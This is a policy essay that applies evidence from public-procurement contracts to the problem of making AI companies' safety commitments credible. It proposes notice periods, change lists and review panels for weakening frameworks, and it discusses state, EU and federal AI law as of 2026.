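In 2007, Acea's inspectors began to score contractors on 136 aspects of safety and quality. A few months later, the company announced that it would use the scores to award future contracts. After the announcement, compliance rose from 25% to more than 80% before the first auction under the new rule, and it later settled at about 90%.

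Acea didn't pay significantly more overall. Prices fell at first, because contractors had to win work to earn a score, and rose once they had good reputations. Long blackouts became less common among Acea's customers relative to other utilities' customers, so the contractors hadn't just learned to please inspectors. Most of the improvement came from firms changing their behaviour, not from bad firms leaving. Firms that had bid suspiciously low before the announcement stopped doing so.

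Governments that buy AI services could keep a similar record of which companies met their dated safety promises, and use it when awarding contracts. Most existing ratings work differently. For instance, Stelling and colleagues score what companies write in their frameworks, and gave one company partial credit for acknowledging that its safeguards were still insufficient. A company can raise such a score by making a bigger promise, even if it doesn't keep it.

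Scoring the promises in a bid wouldn't solve the problem either. Laugwitz (2020), in *Essays on Dynamic Procurement*, shows that an auction that scores both price and quality is no longer the best design for the buyer if the parties renegotiate after costs change.

A delivery score would have its own weaknesses. Acea's contractors improved fastest on the items that counted most towards the score and on those that were cheap to fix. An AI company might similarly publish every report on time while neglecting the security of its weights. Acea could inspect many worksites, but an AI company's promise to pause may come due once in five years or never, so a perfect record on small promises is weak evidence that the company would keep that one. The score should give more weight to costly promises and show which ones have never been tested.

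### Paying when the safeguard works

Acea abandoned the new rule after only 36 auctions because its lawyers worried that the rule breached European procurement law. It went back to awarding contracts on price alone but kept the inspections, and let inspectors block payment after a major violation. Compliance stayed high. The blocked payments may have helped, but contractors had already changed their equipment and management.

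A government could use the same method when it buys AI. Suppose the government agrees to pay Northlake $100 million for a service and holds back $30 million until outside testers confirm that the filters block 99% of dangerous requests. If finishing the filters costs Northlake $20 million, it has good reason to finish them. But the final payment won't be enough to make it delay a model if the delay would cost $200 million in sales to other customers.

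Milestone payments therefore work better for safeguards that cost less than the payment, such as better filters or staff vetting, than for a pause commitment. The contract would also have to specify which systems it covers. Otherwise, Northlake could protect the government's copy of the model and leave the public version unchanged. An agency that urgently needs the service may also pay despite a missed milestone, just as the city with a half-built bridge gives in to its contractor.

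The reward for keeping a promise could be legal protection instead of money. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify AI developers that choose to apply. Certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If a company lost this protection when it stopped meeting the standard, it would be rewarded only while it kept its promise. But people harmed by such misuse might be unable to sue the company, so a weak standard could leave them worse off than no standard.

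### Promises that adjust by formula

Some promises become unreasonable when conditions change. A contract can state how its terms will adjust if that happens, so that neither side has to bargain later.

The economists Engel, Fischer and Galetovic proposed a flexible-term concession for toll roads. Firms bid the total toll revenue they want, and the winner runs the road until it has collected that amount. Ignoring interest, a firm that bids 100 keeps the road for ten years if it collects 10 a year, or twenty if it collects 5. Low traffic therefore gives the firm little reason to ask for new terms. But the firm also has less reason to attract drivers, since more traffic only brings forward the date when it must hand back the road.

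India's power auctions let bidders index their prices to the price of coal. Indexing protects honest bidders from a risk they can't control and removes an excuse for renegotiation. But some companies chose not to use it fully, so a buyer that wants this benefit should make indexing compulsory.

The AI equivalent would be a competitor clause that works like an index. Existing clauses leave most of the decision to the company. Northlake could instead write:

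| Part of the clause | Northlake's terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival has sold an equally dangerous model for 30 days with filters that block less than 99% of dangerous requests |
| Verifier | A testing body that neither company controls |
| Size of adjustment | Northlake's 99% standard falls by half the gap between it and the rival's figure, but never below 90% |
| End | The 99% standard returns after 90 days unless the verifier confirms the finding again |

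If Southmere's filters block 89%, Northlake may close half the gap by lowering its standard to 94%. If they block 69%, closing half the gap would lower Northlake's standard to 84%, so the 90% floor applies. In both cases, Northlake stays stricter than Southmere, as OpenAI's clause also requires.

The clause covers models on sale because a tester can buy access to them. It would miss a dangerous model that a rival used only internally. This gap matters because, in the model of two competing companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), restraint is harder to sustain if each can hide its progress for a while. A company that cheats can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

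### Promises that start when rivals match them

A company could also make a promise that takes effect only when its rivals match it. For example, Northlake could promise to wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor, starting when Southmere promises the same. That way, Northlake would not have to choose between falling behind and breaking its promise.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how much a common rule might slow a race between three AI companies. In the model, the companies get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months when they race and 69 months when the rule binds them all. If only one company slows to the common pace, the others slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and Gan set the strength of competition to produce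 the assumed racing speed, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't forecast its size.

Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies may sometimes restrain themselves without any rule, because a disaster would end both companies' profits. When the danger is low, they race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome. In between, either racing or restraint can be stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Matching promises would probably help most in this middle range, by giving each company a reason to expect restraint from the other.

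Companies that have fallen behind may be the hardest to persuade. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who were losing chose the unsafe option more often. A matching promise might therefore need to let a trailing company catch up before the wait applies to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of restraint, the leader pauses at a chosen point while the follower continues until it catches up.

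A matching promise can also be an unusual kind of lowball bid. Northlake could make a generous offer that depends on a rival it knows will refuse, and get good publicity without ever having to follow through. To make the offer credible, it could name a small group of rivals that might realistically agree and post a bond that takes effect if they do.

### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers argue that the companies reduced the value of paid subscriptions by agreeing to slow AI development. The alleged coordination took place largely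 in public on 12 September, when Amodei called for a slower pace and leaders of the other three companies said they agreed.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. So bonds, delivery plans and a one-sided competitor clause are relatively safe. A matching promise is riskier because, if a court accepted that public replies to an essay can form an agreement, it might treat "we will wait if you will" as an invitation to make one.

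Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said companies could start without one. The Trump administration called Amodei's request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

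The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to move slowly could protect the leading companies from newcomers as well as protect the public. But companies may not need an exemption for everything. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The two federal antitrust agencies could provide that guidance now because, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026), they are updating guidelines on collaboration between competitors that date from 2000.

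Until they do, the safest matching promise would probably cover a specific safeguard instead of the general speed of development. A government agency could propose the terms, and each company could accept or refuse them separately. An outside verifier could confirm that the companies comply without sharing one company's plans with another. A law requiring the safeguard would avoid the problem of private agreement, but the promise would no longer be voluntary.

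### When a small firm promise is better than a large soft one

All these terms work best when a company knows what it is promising. For complex jobs, buyers often pay the contractor's actual costs instead of a fixed price. Herweg and Schmidt summarise a model by Bajari and Tadelis in which a fixed price suits simple work because the contractor keeps any savings. Paying actual costs may be better when the work is complex and will probably need changes, because the changes cause fewer disputes, but the contractor then has no reason to save money.

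Herweg and Schmidt add that the buyer of a complex project may do better to negotiate with one seller than to hold an auction. Unlike a bidder in an auction, a seller in a negotiation has no reason to hide its ideas for a better design, because it has no rival and delay would only shrink the gain the two sides share. The buyer gives up competition on price, so negotiation works best when design improvements matter, later changes are expensive and the buyer bargains from a strong position. Private firms use negotiation widely, and almost half of the private non-residential building projects in one study of Northern California were negotiated.

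In AI safety, promising a result, such as filters that block 99% of dangerous requests, is like signing a fixed-price contract. A company can instead promise effort, such as 50 engineers for two years, as in a cost-based contract. It would open its accounts to an auditor, and the company and a regulator would revise the target as they learn. Promising a result suits safeguards that companies already know how to build. Promising effort is better when nobody knows whether a safeguard is possible, though a company can spend the money and achieve nothing.

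Negotiating before the announcement could also lead the company to reveal what it knows. Northlake might tell a regulator privately that the proposed test is poor, instead of citing the flaw later as a reason to change its promise. But a regulator with nothing to offer or threaten would have little bargaining power.

Companies often have to choose between a large promise with loose terms and a smaller one that they can be held to. Suppose Northlake could make either of these:

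| | Large soft promise | Small firm promise |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the public if kept | 100 | 50 |
| Chance that Northlake keeps it | 30% | 90% |
| Harm to those who relied on it if broken | 20 | 20 |
| Expected value | 16 | 43 |

The large promise is worth 30 on average, minus 14 for the harm when Northlake breaks it, which leaves 16. The small one is worth 45 minus 2, or 43. The large promise would be the better choice only if Northlake had more than about a 53% chance of keeping it.

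This comparison leaves out the work that an ambitious promise can inspire. Anthropic built strong safeguards under a policy that it later loosened, and it might have built less under a modest one. A company could keep some of this benefit by firmly promising the safeguards it knows how to build and publishing the harder ones as goals. To keep those from remaining goals forever, it could set a date for each by which it must either make a firm promise or publicly explain why it won't.

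## Rules for changing a promise after it is made

Even a carefully drafted promise sometimes has to change. Procurement law limits how far a public buyer and its contractor can change their contract after the award, partly to protect losing bidders. AI companies face few such limits. California and the European Union require them to explain changes to their safety frameworks, and New York soon will, but companies can still weaken their promises.

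### When a changed contract needs a new tender

Under Article 72 of the European Union's 2014 procurement directive, a public buyer must hold a new tender before substantially changing a contract. A change is substantial if, for example, the new terms could have let a different bidder win, or if they shift the economic balance in the contractor's favour in a way the contract didn't provide for.

Suppose a city wants a bridge within two years and turns down a cheaper builder that needs three. If the city later gives the winner a third year, it would normally have to run the bidding again, because the cheaper builder could have won on those terms.

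The directive has several exceptions:

| A buyer can avoid a new tender if | Limit |
|---|---|
| The original contract clearly and precisely provided for the change | The contract keeps its overall nature |
| It needs extra work, and switching contractors is impractical and would cause serious inconvenience or much higher costs | 50% of the original price for each change |
| Something happened that a careful buyer couldn't have foreseen | 50% of the original price for each change, and the contract keeps its overall nature |
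| The change is small | 10% of the original price for goods and services or 15% for construction, and less than the value at which EU tender rules apply |

AI promises have no losing bidders to protect, but people do rely on them. Under a similar test, a change would be substantial if someone who relied on the promise might have decided differently under the new terms. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment meets this test, since a researcher who joined because of the commitment might have decided differently without it.

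### What happened when Czech rules became looser

The Czech Republic relaxed its rules in October 2016 to match the directive. Until then, a buyer facing a cost overrun had to hold a new competition or use a special procedure that officials mostly kept for emergencies such as natural disasters. After the reform, the buyer could adjust the contract with the same firm if the total price rose by no more than 30%. The new rules also covered contracts up to three years old, so some firms that had bid under the strict rules could now renegotiate.

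*Easing Renegotiation Rules in Public Procurement* (De Jaegher, Šoltés and Titl, 2023) uses this overlap to separate the effect of renegotiation from the effect of expecting it. Suppose a job costs 100, with a 20% chance of an overrun of 30. A firm that must absorb the overrun bids 106 to break even. If the rules change after it bids, the buyer pays 106 plus any overrun, or 112 on average. A firm that knows about the new rules before bidding bids only 100, and the average final price is 106 again.

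The study covered larger Czech public contracts from 2014 to 2017. Construction firms and their buyers renegotiated about 40% of the contracts awarded a year after the reform, while renegotiation in other industries stayed negligible. De Jaegher and colleagues therefore compared how prices changed in construction with how they changed in other industries.

The results matched the example. Winning bids in construction fell by 3.1% of the estimated contract value. Final prices rose only for contracts that firms had won before the reform and could now renegotiate. For contracts awarded afterwards, extra payments cancelled out the lower bids, so the average final price did not change.

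Firms that had renegotiated more before the reform also seemed to win more often after it. This fits American evidence, cited in the study, that politically connected firms bid low and were three times as likely to renegotiate successfully. But De Jaegher and colleagues found no significant fall in the productivity of winning firms, so the reform may not have shifted much work to less productive builders.

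The comparison is valid only if construction prices would otherwise have moved like prices in other industries. The Czech reform also kept a cap on price increases, so it provides little evidence about what happens when one side can change the terms freely, as an AI company usually can.

### A panel that neither side controls

A cap limits the size of a change but doesn't settle whether the change is justified. Since 2010, a standing panel of five experts in law, engineering and finance has heard disputes over Chile's infrastructure concessions. Either the government or the operator can bring it a technical or economic disagreement. Its recommendations don't bind them, but arbitrators or judges who later hear the case can take them into account. Because the panel already exists when a dispute begins, neither side can pick members to suit its case.

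An AI company's promise has no second party who could bring a complaint, so a similar panel would have to review changes on its own initiative.

### What AI law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their rules on frameworks to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenues above $500 million. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the binding AI Act.

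| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement of the AI Act from August 2026 |
| Duty | Publish the changed framework and a justification | The same | Write a changelog that says how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline | 30 days after a material change | The same | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
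| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | None under the Code; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating the AI Act |
| May the company weaken its promise? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the framework remains "state-of-the-art" and the company still complies with the Act |

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds and the security of model weights, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company must comply with its framework, but it can write a weaker one and comply with that instead.

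The 30-day deadline also lets a company benefit from a change before explaining it. Northlake could loosen a safeguard on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish its reasons a month later.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A changelog that called a looser safeguard "stronger" might break this rule. A vague changelog would be safer for the company, so the ban could discourage detail.

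New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But the text published by the New York State Senate lets a new state office make rules and consider further publication requirements. The office might therefore be able to demand more detail about changes without a new law.

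The EU's Code of Practice has the most demanding rule, requiring a changelog for every update, however small (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). The company doesn't have to publish the full changelog, though, so employees and customers may never see it. A company can also withdraw from the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It would still have to comply with the AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

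Fines under the AI Act could be much larger than those in the American states. If Northlake had a turnover of €10 billion, the EU could fine it up to €300 million.

### Why reasons are not enough

A duty to justify a revision doesn't require the company to list what it changed. Suppose Northlake loosens six safeguards, tightens two and writes, "We have updated our security standards to reflect new evidence about threats." The reason could be true and sensible for all eight changes, but a reader couldn't tell which safeguards Northlake had changed or in which direction. A list would show, for example, that the filter standard had fallen from 99% to 95%, and the reader could then ask whether the evidence supported that change.

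Zhu argues that publication laws should require companies to list each change to a commitment. Neither SB 53 nor the Code does so, and SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification". Companies' voluntary accounts of their changes leave out many revisions, which suggests that companies won't provide a full list on their own.

A marked-up text shows every edit but not which edits matter, so deleting "match or" from a framework's scope looks as minor as correcting a comma. Zhu found that the marked-up text of version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy showed all five material changes, but that the changelog and version history did not make two of them clear.

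Readers also need the old text to check what changed. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, with wording close to California's law. Zhu found that the framework's changelog described four versions, but that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so readers couldn't check the changelog against them.

### A rule for AI promises

A company could adopt the following rule itself, or a government could require it:

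| Part of the rule | Terms |
|---|---|
| What counts as a change | Any edit to a commitment, including one made without a new version number, and any new reading that makes an old term less demanding |
| Notice | The company announces a weakening 60 days before it takes effect, but can strengthen a promise immediately |
| Marked-up text | The company shows every edit since the previous version and keeps all old versions online |
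| List of changes | For each material change, the company gives the old term, the new term, the direction and the reason; a change that is stricter in one way and looser in another counts as a weakening |
| Outside review | A standing panel publishes its opinion on each weakening within 30 days, and the board must reply publicly before the change takes effect |
| Near a threshold | The company can't weaken a threshold's safeguards if it expects a model to reach that threshold within six months; if a model reaches it within six months of the notice anyway, the old safeguards apply to that model |
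| Urgent corrections | A correction takes effect at once if the panel agrees that keeping the old term would leave people less safe; it expires after 60 days unless the company completes the normal procedure |

The panel would check whether the company already knew its stated reason for the change when it made the promise, and whether it was replacing the protection it wanted to drop. As in Chile, the panel's opinion wouldn't normally be binding, because the company may know its own systems better than the panel. But the company would have to answer the panel publicly before it benefited from the change.

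The rule for changes near a threshold needs a test that doesn't depend only on the company's forecast, since a company in a hurry could predict that its next model would fall just short. The EU Code already asks companies to estimate when a model will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached. If the forecast is wrong, outsiders can still compare the date of the notice with the date the model reached the threshold.

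Northlake could make much of this enforceable by putting it in its framework, because California could then fine the company for ignoring its own notice period. Deleting the notice period would weaken the framework, so it would also need 60 days' notice. A fine of $1 million still wouldn't deter a company that expected to gain $200 million from an early release, so the rule would also need a larger penalty or a bond.

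### Testing the rule on Anthropic's insider change

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded more of its own employees from the threats that its third-level security had to stop. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The rule would have worked as follows:

1. Notice: if Anthropic had announced the change on 14 May, it couldn't have taken effect before 13 July. To use the new wording on the release date of 22 May, Anthropic would have had to announce it by 23 March.
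2. Marked-up text: Anthropic published one, so the rule would have required nothing new here.
3. List of changes: Anthropic would have had to label the new definition of an insider as looser. It couldn't have described the change only as "a minor revision".
4. Outside review: the panel would have asked for the internal security reviews from that spring. It might have accepted Anthropic's argument about models that automate AI research and rejected its weaker one about biological weapons.
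5. Near a threshold: Anthropic was about to release a model that it had to treat as having crossed a threshold, so the old standard would have applied to Opus 4 whatever the panel thought.
6. Urgent corrections: this route would have been closed, because protecting the weights against more employees wouldn't have made anyone less safe.

Anthropic would then have had to meet the old standard, delay Opus 4 or openly break its policy. If its security already met the old standard, the rule would have caused almost no extra work or delay. If the old standard was a mistake, Anthropic would have had to do unnecessary security work and perhaps release the model late.

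Anthropic's officers could also have avoided the old standard by declaring that Opus 4 needed only second-level protection. A strict rule about changing safeguards therefore gives a company more reason to deny that a model needs them, so outsiders should check that decision too.

The rule would have had less effect on the removal of Anthropic's pause commitment. If Anthropic had given notice on 24 February 2026, the change could have taken effect on 25 April, well before the company announced on 10 November that it had met its new research threshold. Employees would have had two months' warning, and the panel could have asked why Anthropic didn't narrow the exception instead of dropping the general promise. But Anthropic could still have gone ahead. The rule mainly guards against last-minute edits, and it wouldn't stop a company that renegotiates early and openly.

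### Could the rule backfire?

One objection is that strict rules lock in mistakes. If Northlake discovers that its 99% filter test mostly blocks chemistry homework, making it keep the test protects nobody. Strict rules can also cause breaches. De Jaegher and colleagues point out that in Cameron's study of American power contracts, firms that won under rigid systems were more likely to break their contracts. An AI company that can't easily revise a bad promise may ignore it instead.

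The proposed rule allows revision, so the drawback is mainly delay. Northlake could add its better test the same day and drop the old one after 60 days. If the old test did real harm, the panel could let Northlake drop it immediately. A company can also plan for foreseeable changes by saying from the start exactly when and how a term will adjust, as the EU directive allows.

Even so, 60 days is a long time in AI, and a company might have to run a poor test on an important model while it waits. The rule also sends some improvements to the panel. OpenAI's 2025 method for judging safeguards was better than the old one in some ways but also gave the company more discretion, so it would count as a weakening. The notice period could be shorter for changes to testing methods than for changes to release conditions, since a poor test is more likely to need a quick fix.

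Another objection is that companies will promise less if they can't easily back out. The Czech evidence supports this, since firms bid lower when renegotiation became easier, and a lower bid is the equivalent of promising more safety. Tighter rules for AI promises would probably lead companies to promise less, and they might leave their most ambitious promises out of their frameworks.

But Czech buyers didn't end up paying less when firms bid lower, because the savings disappeared in renegotiation. If AI companies behave the same way, stricter rules for changing promises would lead to smaller promises without reducing the safety that companies deliver, and people who rely on those promises would have a better idea of what they were getting. The Czech buyers who lost money were those whose contracts became renegotiable after the firms had bid. An employee who accepts a job because of a strict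 policy is in a similar position if the company later makes the policy easier to change.

The analogy to lowball bids is weakest for ambitious promises that inspire extra safety work. Companies could still publish such promises as goals, but they shouldn't be able to turn an existing commitment into a goal without going through the procedure for changing commitments.

### Federal proposals in autumn 2026

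A federal law could set minimum standards that no company could revise alone, but it could also override the state rules on changes without providing an equivalent. The main bill before Congress in the autumn was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with support from both parties. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor.

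Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and no other agency could suspend a model.

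Independent evaluators would register with the department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Critics objected that the draft set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The White House accord has a similar weakness, since companies hire their own auditors.

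The draft would also have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Depending on the wording, it could have removed the requirements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act to publish and justify changes to frameworks. Anthropic admitted that this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Amodei took a stricter line in his essay of 30 November. He wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Amodei also wrote that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarise his five principles, each of which would limit what a company could later change:

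| Principle | What the law would require | What a company could no longer change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Whether and when it assesses risk |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block releases and internal training | Who has the final say on unacceptable risk |
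| Embedded evaluators | Access for outside experts similar to an employee's | Whether outsiders can see its safety work |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | For example, a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors | The length of the wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Limits on training or releasing models whose abilities have outgrown their safety and security | Whether it must stop when safeguards fall behind |

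The last principle resembles the pause commitment that Anthropic removed in February, except that it would bind every frontier company. Amodei's position fits Anthropic's argument that a company shouldn't have to stop alone. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that defects can put the public at risk.

Amodei's proposal would also give the government much broader power to block a model than Anthropic's leaked draft would. The power would cover internal training as well as releases, and Amodei asked for a well-defined administrative process so that a court order would not be the only route. But his essay sets out principles, and a bill based on them could still define "unacceptable risk" narrowly.

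Anthropic has tried some of these ideas, though only as experiments. It could show that it expects to keep them by moving the 14-day wait into its framework and adding a notice period.

Congress may be more willing to act in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. A bipartisan group had already announced its own plan on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

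If Congress passes nothing, New York's new office could still try to use its rulemaking power to require a list of changes with each revised framework. The largest companies would then have to prepare this list for New York, and readers everywhere could use it.
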